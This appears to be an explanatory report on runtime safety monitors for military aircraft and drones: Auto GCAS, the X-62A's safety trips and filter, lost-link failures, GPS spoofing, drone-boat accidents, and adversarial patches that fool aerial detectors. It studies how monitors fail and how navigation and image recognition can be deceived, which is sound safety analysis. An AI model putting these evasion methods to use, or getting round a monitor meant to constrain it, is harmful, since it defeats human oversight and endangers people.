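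Before the Air Force put Auto GCAS into service, a test team flew 141 hours and performed about 1,600 automatic recoveries, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli business said it had saved at least that many when she announced that Israel would install it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The total may be out of date, because Lockheed Martin's page still lists installations due in 2020 as planned. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

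Counting these rescues takes judgement, since someone has to decide whether the pilot would have recovered alone. The Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 rescues, while Lockheed Martin counts one, according to EurAsian Times. Even the lowest count for the F-16 is impressive for a system with such a narrow purpose. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of those. The US Navy will also begin installing it on its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic warfare jets, according to Aviation Week (2026).

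### The X-62A tests

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental control software. In December 2022, machine-learning programs flew it for the first time. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported 12 flights in 16 days. Some programs fought simulated enemies at long range, and others fought them in close-range dogfights.

The dogfighting agents came from Air Combat Evolution, a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The tests became harder over time, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks in which the X-62A flew nose to nose with a human-piloted F-16. The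 jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which is little more than a second apart if that was their closing speed.

Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could disconnect the AI with a switch. Kohler reports that they never had to use it during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the AI agents flew safely enough for the pilots watching them, but it doesn't cover the programme's other flights or show how often the aircraft's automatic protection took over.

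The Air Current reports that engineers proved the X-62A's "safety trips" in the late 1990s and left them unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for machine learning. The system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. The pilot therefore takes over an aircraft that is already recovering, which is a much easier job than the Patriot crews had. But Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve.

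The safety trips also sped up the research. They did not depend on the agents, so the Air Force Research Laboratory's team could change an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours. Over the 21 flights, the dogfighting team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, which would normally require extensive new safety testing.

A filter can enforce a limit without switching abruptly to a backup. It changes each command from the pilot or agent by the smallest amount that keeps the aircraft safe. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which such a filter steered an X-62A flown by a neural network away from another aircraft.

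The X-62A flew with a filter called Guardrails in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter passed all 14 planned trials, including some in which a pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. Fourteen trials are too few to show that failures are rare, because a filter that failed in nearly one trial in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The mathematics behind the filter is a stronger argument for it, and the flights show that the mathematics can work on a real jet.

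### Towards aircraft without pilots

In April 2026, an AI agent on the X-62A used live infrared data to make 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. A parallel experiment tested updated safety rules meant to keep another supplier's agent within limits set by the operator.

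In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a special kit. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. DARPA hopes the project will eventually help human pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft. *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges) describes a step in that direction, an exercise in which the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones.

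A drone has no safety pilot to take over once the backup software has stabilized it, so the software has to keep flying it, perhaps for a long time if the drone has also lost the link to its operator. Circling at a safe height may be enough to avoid a crash, but over enemy territory it makes the drone an easy target.

An AI can also take control from a human pilot. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that in late 2025 an agent on the X-62A responded to a simulated missile warning by performing an evasive manoeuvre without any action from the pilot. Such a system could save a pilot who reacts too slowly, but it is harder to make trustworthy than Auto GCAS, which has a map of the ground and only one manoeuvre to perform. An evasion system has to choose a response to a missile whose path may change, and a false warning could trigger an unnecessary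 violent turn.

### What a monitor cannot check

A monitor works well when engineers can write the limit as numbers, such as a minimum altitude or the coordinates of a boundary that the aircraft must not cross. There is no equally simple test of whether a target is lawful. That can depend on who is inside a building, whether a soldier is trying to surrender, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The aircraft's sensors may not detect any of this.

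Simple limits can still prevent some unlawful attacks. For example, a monitor could block weapon releases near hospitals or outside an approved area and time. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends monitoring beyond collision avoidance by testing whether a vehicle's commands would still let it reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. But these checks all rely on measurable quantities, which aren't enough to establish that an attack is lawful. A no-strike zone protects a hospital only if someone has put the hospital on the map, and a target outside every no-strike zone may still be unlawful. Adding a second AI model to assess lawfulness wouldn't solve the problem, because that model would be about as hard to verify as the one it was monitoring.

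Weapons also have a much smaller recoverable set than aircraft. A jet in a dive can pull up, but a bomb that nobody can redirect is unrecoverable once the aircraft releases it, so any check has to finish before release.

Even a simple altitude limit fails if the monitor's own sensors are wrong. If a fault or a false signal makes the aircraft in the 30-degree dive appear 200 metres higher than it is, the switch acts at an indicated 340 metres. The true height is then 140 metres, and the aircraft hits the ground. Auto GCAS depends on satellite navigation and its terrain map, so a false position could also make it compare the aircraft's height with the wrong terrain.

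Designers guard against this by checking that each component is still sending data and that the values are reasonable. Such checks would catch a sudden jump of several kilometres, but a skilled attacker would try to keep false values plausible. If Auto GCAS detects a failure in a system it depends on, it will not start a recovery, because bad data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. This is sensible in an F-16, where a conscious pilot can still pull up, but a drone has nobody on board to do so.

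Limits can conflict as well. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and the safest escape crosses a border, separate monitors may command different manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, much as a human pilot would, so the aircraft may cross the border to avoid the crash. A single system that handles both limits together might find a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

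A safety buffer that is too large could stop an aircraft from flying low enough to hide from enemy radar, or make the software break off a useful attack. Auto GCAS lets the pilot accept less protection for a low-level flight. With an AI pilot, a person has to set the buffer before take-off or change it over a radio link, and the AI must not be able to turn the monitor off.

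## Drones that lose their control link, their position or their software

A safety pilot in the X-62A can switch off the AI and fly the jet home, but a drone's operator can intervene only over a radio link, which hills, faults and enemy jammers can cut. Engineers therefore give drones a lost-link procedure, stored instructions that the drone follows when it loses contact with its operator.

A drone's procedure for losing its control link depends on its other systems. A drone that has lost only its link can fly home. If it also can't determine its position, it has no reliable way to find home, and if its software has failed, the procedure may not run.

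### The default actions

No default action is safe everywhere, as the table shows.

| Default action | Where it makes sense | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Friendly airspace with working navigation | The drone's position is false, or the route home crosses busy airspace |
| Loiter | A short interruption, such as a hill in the way | Over enemy guns, or when fuel is low |
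| Land | A small drone above empty ground | Above a crowd or a road, or where the enemy can collect it |
| Stop | A ground vehicle or boat with nothing else nearby | In traffic, including other drones |
| Continue | A reconnaissance flight along a planned route | An armed drone whose target may have changed |
| Destroy itself | Above empty sea, or to keep secrets from an enemy | Near people, or when the alarm is false |

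The best choice can also change during a flight, so a careful designer combines several of these actions. A drone might loiter for five minutes in case the link returns, then fly home, and ditch in the sea if it runs short of fuel on the way. Combat makes the choice harder. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* asks whether Taranis, an experimental British stealth aircraft, would loiter or return if its satellite link failed, and what it would do if someone attacked it in the meantime.

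Destroying the vehicle is sometimes the safest choice. In March 2012 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, could not lock on to the automatic system that guides it onto a ship's deck. According to NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps*, operators made several approaches, then moved the aircraft a safe distance from the frigate USS Simpson and ditched it. Their control link still worked, so they could judge the distance themselves. But a self-destruct function can start by mistake. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot cites a Defense Department test report in which a Fire Scout operator's headset wire pressed the spacebar and started the self-destruct mechanism, although the blog considers the headlines about the incident sensational.

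### The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington

On 2 August 2010 another Fire Scout took off from the Navy's Patuxent River base in Maryland on a routine test flight. Its operators lost the control link about 75 minutes later. The helicopter should have returned to base immediately, but it flew north-northwest at 2,000 feet for about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. It came within 40 miles of the city, according to Security Magazine. AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010) reports that commanders considered shooting it down.

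FlightGlobal (2010) reported that the operators regained control by switching to another ground control station. They then landed the helicopter at Webster Field, a smaller airfield belonging to the same base. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* says there were no reported conflicts with crewed aircraft.

Operators can tell at once that a link has failed, because the drone's data stop arriving. They have more trouble detecting a failure of the lost-link procedure, because the drone can no longer report where it is going. Someone has to track it by other means, such as radar, and compare its path with the one it should be flying.

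The Navy told FlightGlobal that a "software anomaly" had let the helicopter deviate from its programmed procedures. According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), the software error combined with an action by a user. The Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts, wrote a software modification, restricted how the aircraft could operate and expected to resume flights in early September.

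The Navy also pointed out that the fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since 2006. Those hours are weak evidence that the lost-link procedure works, because it runs only when the link fails. A fleet could fly for years without testing the procedure under the conditions that make it fail. To find out whether it works, engineers have to cut the link on purpose, many times and with the aircraft in different states.

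The second control station was a good backup because it did not depend on the helicopter's faulty return procedure. It would have been much less useful if an enemy had been jamming the link.

### The RQ-170 and the Texas spoofing test

In December 2011 Iran captured a US RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth drone that the CIA was using for surveillance. The drone had only minor damage to its undercarriage. An anonymous Iranian engineer claimed in The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had overpowered the drone's GPS signal with a false one, so that the drone landed itself in Iran as if it had reached its home base.

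A US official called Iran's claim to have hijacked a US spy drone with a GPS hack "ludicrous" in Fox News' *Iran hijacked spy drone with GPS hack ridiculous official says*. The US military blamed a malfunction, according to Silicon UK's *Iranians Claim Hack Brought Down US Drone Spy Plane*.

Outside experts had more specific doubts. Iran would first have had to find a stealth aircraft, which John Bumgarner of the US Cyber Consequences Unit, a think tank, said would be "almost like science fiction", according to the Iran Times. The newspaper considered the next step, jamming the drone's signal, easier because GPS is inherently vulnerable. UAS Vision's *Experts Rubbish Iran's RQ-170 GPS Hi-jacking Claim* adds that a spoofer would need to know the drone's location to within metres. It also says Iran could plausibly have been jamming GPS around its uranium enrichment sites. Jamming needs far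 less precision than spoofing, so it could have caused the loss, perhaps together with a fault in how the drone handled missing signals.

The malfunction theory is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the drone came down almost undamaged. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*, from a University of Texas research group, notes that neither the CIA nor the Defense Department had explained this. The public evidence doesn't settle what happened, and both governments had motives that could color their accounts, Iran to boast and the United States to deny.

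On 19 June 2012, the Texas group used false GPS signals to make a small civilian helicopter drone descend, in a test that the US Department of Homeland Security organized at White Sands in New Mexico. The drone was hovering at about 60 feet. According to Wired's *Drone Hijacking?* (2012), the researchers sent the signals from a hilltop a kilometre away, using a device that cost about $1,000 and software that had taken four years to develop. The signals indicated that the drone was rising straight up, so the autopilot made it descend, as Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Drone Hack*. AIN's *US investigating spoofing* (2012) reports that a manual override stopped the descent 10 feet above the ground.

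The 2012 demonstration proves that spoofing could take over a drone's flight path, but it only modestly supports Iran's claim. The researchers knew exactly where their target was, and the target relied on the civilian GPS signal, which is unencrypted and much easier to imitate than the military one. AIN treated the Iranian capture as a more advanced example of spoofing, which assumes that the engineer was telling the truth.

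The override in Texas also needed somebody who could see the helicopter falling and still had a link to it. An enemy who jams the link and spoofs the position removes that safeguard. The drone then needs a sensor that the enemy's signals cannot affect. In the Texas test, for example, an altimeter that measures air pressure would have shown that the helicopter was not climbing, and the mismatch with GPS could have triggered the autopilot to stop using the satellite data.

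### The drone boats of 2025

The US Navy's drone boats failed in 2025 with no enemy involved. The boats were part of Replicator, a $1 billion Pentagon programme to buy thousands of drones by August 2025.

In May the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that used Lattice, autonomy software from the US defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at more than a dozen. They became a hazard to the other vessels in the exercise, although idling is a sensible failsafe for a single boat in open water. Crews worked through the night, towing boats ashore until 9 a.m.

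The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors wrote in a follow-up report of "continuous operational security violations, safety violations" and misguidance by Anduril. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately. Anduril replied that a software fault had forced crews to tow several boats ashore, and that it had fixed the fault before testing resumed. In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky also reports the company's argument that large trials, which combine systems built on different assumptions, are the right place for such problems to surface.

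That argument is fair, since a fault found in a test won't first appear in a war. But besides complaining that the software had failed, the sailors said that the company's representatives had misguided the military, and the reply that Chomsky reports does not address that.

The second accident happened on 23 June in Channel Islands Harbor, California, where support boats were towing drone boats out to sea. One drone boat accelerated past its tow boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the drone's engine. The Navy did not say whether a person sent the command or a malfunction caused it. It halted the activity for a safety stand-down and added safety procedures.

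Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives a more detailed account:

1. The crews had put the drones' engines in neutral and turned their autonomy mode off for the tow.
2. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one drone a message that disabled its safety lock, which was there to keep it out of autonomy mode.
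3. Autonomy mode somehow came on. Its rules required the drone to stay 80 metres away from all other objects.
4. The drone sped away from the towboat but was still tied to it. It swerved from side to side and pulled the towboat over.
5. It then turned back towards the captain in the water, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered his boat between them, and a third boat picked the man up.

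The incident lasted three minutes. The 80-metre rule would have helped prevent collisions at sea, but a boat on a tow rope could not comply with it. The towboat's captain, the person in most danger, had no way to take control of the drone.

L3Harris, which made this drone's autonomy software, said that the operator was not its employee and that the software had already proved able to run several kinds of uncrewed vehicle, including ones from different manufacturers. After the accident, the boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. These changes make the same mistake less likely, but they would not obviously help a towboat captain whose drone is already moving. He would need his own stop control.

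In July, one drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, according to *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation republished by Dawn. The boats came from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat as approaching at high speed. Stopping is safe only if everything nearby can detect and avoid the stopped boat, and in a test of uncrewed boats much of the nearby traffic may also be running experimental software.

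The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the June and July accidents. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The unit did not explain the pause, so the pause does not prove that L3Harris's software caused the collision.

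The US Navy has continued its drone boat program. In June 2026 the GAO, Congress's audit office, told the Navy to improve how it develops autonomous systems (Ceder 2026, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*). By October a medium-sized drone boat was on its first deployment (Seck 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats*).

### Jamming in Ukraine

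Drones in Ukraine routinely lose their control link because both sides jam them. Anduril sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones there early in the war, and they struggled, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. A person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could ruin a flight plan. Anduril replied that everyone was having problems with jamming at the time, and that the updated model it delivered in December 2023 dealt with them.

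Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming by replacing the radio link with a thin cable that unwinds behind them as they fly. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that these drones now make up 70 per cent of those the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But the cable limits the drone's range, and the drone still needs a lost-link procedure in case the cable snaps.

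Visual navigation replaces the satellite signal. The drone's software tracks how the ground moves from one camera frame to the next and estimates how far the drone has flown. Small errors in this estimate add up. An error of 2 per cent of the distance flown puts the drone 400 metres off course after 20 kilometres. The software can correct this by matching the camera's view to a stored map, as long as the ground still resembles the map. Snow, fog, darkness and heavy shelling can prevent a match.

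A drone that attacks by crashing into its target flies low at the end of its flight and often loses its control link. With terminal guidance, the operator selects a target on the screen, and the software steers the drone towards it even if the picture stops arriving. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that he had used this kind of guidance to hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. "Without additional guidance we wouldn't have reached it," he said, as quoted in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*.

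The best-known figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. She writes that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. A unit would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* describes a version of these systems in which the AI flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres.

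These numbers may overstate the gain against jamming. The study draws on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, and manufacturers have an interest in high figures. Part of the gain also comes from helping unskilled pilots rather than from resisting jamming. The low starting point is credible, though, because Anduril gives a similar hit rate of 10 to 15 per cent for many drones under heavy jamming early in the war.

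In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Stepanenko (2025) was sceptical about Russian and Ukrainian AI drones as of June 2025. The technology has since spread. According to The Strategist, the Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov says Russia is already making extensive use of two types of strike drone with onboard target recognition and terminal guidance.

Neither side can count on jamming to keep working. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming. Links can also fail for other reasons. Ukraine has been shooting down more jet-powered drones, but disruptions to the satellite internet service Starlink threaten that progress, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite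 Starlink disruptions* (2026).

### Should an armed drone continue without its link?

Jamming can cut a drone's control link before it reaches the tank it was sent to attack. If the drone then gives up, the enemy can protect the tank with a jammer, which may cost little and can stop one drone after another. Soldiers who were relying on the attack may die. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that drones should instead carry a version of "commander's intent", the statement of purpose that lets human soldiers adapt when they cannot reach headquarters.

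If the drone continues, nobody can call it off, even if the tank's crew surrenders, friendly troops capture the tank, or a bus full of civilians stops beside it. The drone also cannot determine why its link failed. The cause might be a hill, a broken antenna or its own side's jammer, and the argument about enemy jamming doesn't apply in those cases.

The law of armed conflict does not clearly settle whether lethal decisions require human input. According to the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, some states and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that they do, while others answer that the law requires competent analysis, but not necessarily by a human. States in the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for using force (CNAS, 2021), but they are still discussing how much human involvement this takes. US Directive 3000.09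 allows a weapon to seek further operator input in some circumstances, but a drone cannot do this once it has lost contact with its operator.

The two sides often have different drones in mind. One is a drone that loses its link in the last kilometre, after its operator has selected a tank. At 100 kilometres per hour, it will arrive within 36 seconds. Nobody can recall it in that time, but armies have long accepted the same limit with artillery shells. The other is a drone that searches a large area for an hour and attacks whatever its model labels a tank. The software then chooses the individual target, within a category that a person has set.

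A time limit reduces the chance that events will overtake the order to attack. Suppose something that would make a commander cancel the attack happens on average once every ten hours, at random. The chance P that it happens during t hours without a link is:

P = 1 − e^(−t/10)

For 36 seconds, which is 0.01 hours, P is about 0.1 per cent. For a full hour it is about 9.5 per cent.

Limiting the search area reduces the number of objects the model can mistake for a target. If there are two civilian vehicles per square kilometre and the model mislabels one in 100 as a tank, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce about two false targets, while a search of one square kilometre would produce about 0.02. Selecting the target in advance reduces the risk further because the software only has to follow one object, though it can still lose that object in smoke and lock on to another.

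The case for letting a drone continue is strong when all three limits are in place, but continuing without them is hard to defend near civilians. The disagreement is mainly about cases in between, such as a drone that hunts for vehicles in a small area which held no civilians at launch. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses an unconfirmed report of a less restricted case. In a test around mid-2024, ten drones reportedly cut their own communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck with no human input in the final decision. The CSIS study, published in March 2025, had found no such full autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield.

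Some of these limits are more reliable under attack than others. A time limit needs only an onboard clock. An area limit fails if spoofing gives the drone a false position, because the drone can then leave the permitted area while its navigation system places it inside. A limit to a preselected target depends on image recognition, which an enemy can try to fool. A commander who expects spoofing should therefore set a short time limit even when the permitted area is small.

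Regaining the link also carries a risk. A second Modern War Institute article considers a weapon that has correctly reduced its own permission to fire because jamming has degraded its sensors. If the link then returns briefly, or one clean position update arrives, software that simply reverses its earlier step would restore full permission at once. An enemy could trigger this by easing the jamming for a few seconds. The conditions for restoring permission should therefore be stricter than those for reducing it. For example, the software could require a stable link for a full minute, a position that agrees with a second sensor, and a new order from the operator.

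## Decoys and printed patterns that fool image recognition

A drone that has lost its radio link may depend on image recognition to find or follow its target. An enemy can interfere with that recognition by changing how the target looks, without sending any signal.

In August 2023, satellite photographs showed tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Tyres later appeared on other types of Russian aircraft. DroneXL (2024) reported that by October 2024 the bombers at Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing.

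The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) quotes Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, as saying that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

This is plausible because some missiles have an image-matching seeker, which compares the view from an infrared camera with stored pictures of targets. Ukraine had received Storm Shadow missiles with such seekers before the tyres appeared. Radio jamming doesn't affect these seekers, but a change in the target's appearance might. Russia had already painted large parts of some Black Sea Fleet warships black around the time Ukraine began using Storm Shadow, very likely to break up their outlines, according to The War Zone.

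But the photographs show only that the tyres were there. Moore described their effect on computer vision models and did not say that any missile had missed because of them. Infrared seekers measure heat rather than colour, so a result with ordinary photographs may not apply to them.

In June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked several Russian air bases in Operation Spiderweb. Video from Ukraine's security service showed drones flying over and under Russian aircraft, some with tyres on them, This Is Tucson reported. One target, an An-12 cargo plane, had tyres on its wings, according to The Moscow Times (2025). The tyres did not keep the drones away, but this was a poor test of Moore's explanation. The security service said that human operators and AI had flown the drones jointly, and a person watching the video can recognize an aircraft with tyres on it. Experts cited by This Is Tucson also suggested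 that the tyres were simply meant to offer some primitive protection against explosions.

Tyres are cheap enough that Russia might put them on aircraft wings even if they rarely fooled image recognition. Moore worried that if retraining a model to recognize aircraft with tyres took six months, the enemy could put something else on the wings the next day.

### How a patch differs from camouflage and decoys

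Camouflage makes a real object hard to see, while a decoy is a fake object meant to attract the enemy's attention. Ukraine, for example, built wooden copies of US HIMARS rocket launchers to draw Russian missiles. Both camouflage and decoys can fool people as well as software.

An adversarial patch works only on software, because it exploits features that a particular model has learned to rely on, such as colours and textures that people hardly notice.

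The tyres fall somewhere in between. There is no public evidence that anyone arranged them to exploit a particular model. They may just make a bomber look unlike the bombers in the training images, which would be a distribution shift deliberately caused by the enemy. Researchers are also combining patches with camouflage. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes adversarial patterns in a fixed set of colours, much like ordinary military camouflage, but does not claim that they would hide anything in the real world.

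An attacker may want the model to miss a real object (evasion) or to report one that does not exist (a false detection). Evasion can let an armoured column arrive unnoticed. A false detection can lead a unit to waste a missile, reveal its position by firing, or kill people near the supposed target.

Evasion is also harder for people to catch. Suppose a drone takes 10,000 pictures and its detector passes 100 of them to an analyst. The analyst can reject every false alarm among the 100 but will never see a truck that the detector missed in the other 9,900. In IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks recommends keeping people involved because adversarial attacks on AI rarely fool them, but he notes that surveillance systems collect far too much data for people to check it all.

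To be worth using, a patch should work better than the cheap alternatives. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that armies already have low-tech ways to hide vehicles and create false ones. One clear advantage of a patch is that it can be small, whereas a camouflage net for a large aircraft is difficult to put up quickly and may still leave a recognizable outline.

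A military can use decoys without knowing which model the enemy uses, but the decoys have to be convincing. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would not be enough by itself to fool modern algorithms. He wanted decoys that also imitate the activity and signals around a real aircraft.

### Patches on aircraft and cars

TNO, a Dutch research organization, led an early study of patches for military aircraft. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) digitally added patches to aircraft in 850 aerial and satellite images and ran the YOLOv2 detector on the images. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more real objects and gives fewer false alarms. Any patch hides part of the aircraft, so they also tested random-noise patches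 of the same size for comparison.

| Patch | Share of the box around the aircraft | Score with random noise | Score with adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The small patch is the most impressive result, because random noise of that size had little effect. Noise the size of the large patch nearly halved the score. Without this comparison, readers would have mistaken the effect of covering part of the aircraft for an effect of the pattern. Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch to have a similar effect in real life but did not test one.

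In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues in Adelaide tried to fool the YOLOv3 object detector by putting printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three cars. They filmed a street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They then ran YOLOv3 on 5,783 frames with patches and 1,568 without.

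The patches reduced the detector's confidence by 25 to 85 per cent, depending on the car and the conditions. The smaller reductions may not hide a car. If the detector reports anything that scores above 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 would still be detected after a 25 per cent reduction, which leaves 0.675, but would be missed after an 85 per cent reduction, which leaves 0.135.

On the street, light made a modest difference to how well the roof patch worked. The patch cut the white car's average score by 80 per cent in shade and 72 per cent in sun, and the grey car's by about 75 per cent in both. It also worked on moving cars. Location made a bigger difference, since the white car's score fell by only 25 per cent in the sunny car park. Du and colleagues also laid printed strips on the ground around the cars, which had worked better than roof patches in digital tests but did worse on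 the real street.

The researchers tested weather only by using software to add rain, snow and fog to images. On the street images, the roof patch reduced confidence by an average of 71 per cent without the added weather and 62 per cent with it.

The physical test had no printed random pattern for comparison. In the digital tests, random patterns on the roofs reduced confidence by 29 per cent on the street and 51 per cent in the car park. Some of the effect on the real cars may therefore have come from covering their roofs, whatever the pattern. Woo and Lee found the same problem in new digital tests on the street scene (*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, 2026). An adversarial roof patch reduced the detector's average precision from 56 to 6, but a random patch also reduced it, to 20. Their physical results repeat the Adelaide figures, so they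 are not a second field test.

Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, got a very different result. They had a drone follow a Jeep around a property in the California desert and recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They tested printed patches on four versions of a detector called Faster R-CNN and found them "entirely ineffective".

Both studies gave the attacker full knowledge of a detector. Hartnett and colleagues ran all four versions of their detector on every video, including the version each patch was designed to fool, so knowing the model was not enough. The Adelaide team had also designed its patches using pictures of the street and car park where it tested them, taken from the same heights. The RAND team's patches had to work in a new place, with glare, dust and trees in the way, and from at least twice as high.

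An enemy in a war would probably be closer to the RAND team's position, since it would not know where or how high the drone would fly. It might not know the model either, unless it had stolen a copy or the model was based on a public one. But the RAND experiment was limited, because its researchers judged some results by eye and none of their detectors was made for that site.

### Distance and viewing angle

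Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the effect of distance in a simulation, where they could control the camera's position exactly. They tested SegFormer-B0, a model that labels each pixel of an image as vehicle or something else. The table shows how often a roof patch hid a vehicle that the model recognized without the patch, with the camera looking almost straight down.

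| Height of the camera (metres) | Vehicle images | Vehicles hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 | 68 | 69.1% |
| 30–40 | 55 | 18.2% |
| 40–50 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 50–63 | 55 | 3.6% |

The images showed only three vehicles, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the decline is steep. Across all heights, the patch succeeded in 29 per cent of cases when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical and never when it was more than 60 degrees from vertical. Time of day made less difference, with success rates of 17 per cent in the morning and 11 per cent in the evening.

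Distance weakens a patch mainly because the camera records less of its detail. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a patch two metres wide is about 36 pixels across. From twice the height, the same camera records it as 18 pixels across, and the fine parts of the pattern blur together. A longer lens captures more detail from the same height, so a patch might fool a drone with one from much higher up.

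The type of model also mattered a lot. Shrestha and colleagues tried the patches on four detectors that draw boxes around objects. The patches hid at most 2.6 percentage points more vehicles than an ordinary printed design of the same size. In the successful examples they show, the vehicle's score fell from between 0.57 and 0.90 to just under 0.5. A slightly lower threshold would have detected those vehicles but also caused more false alarms.

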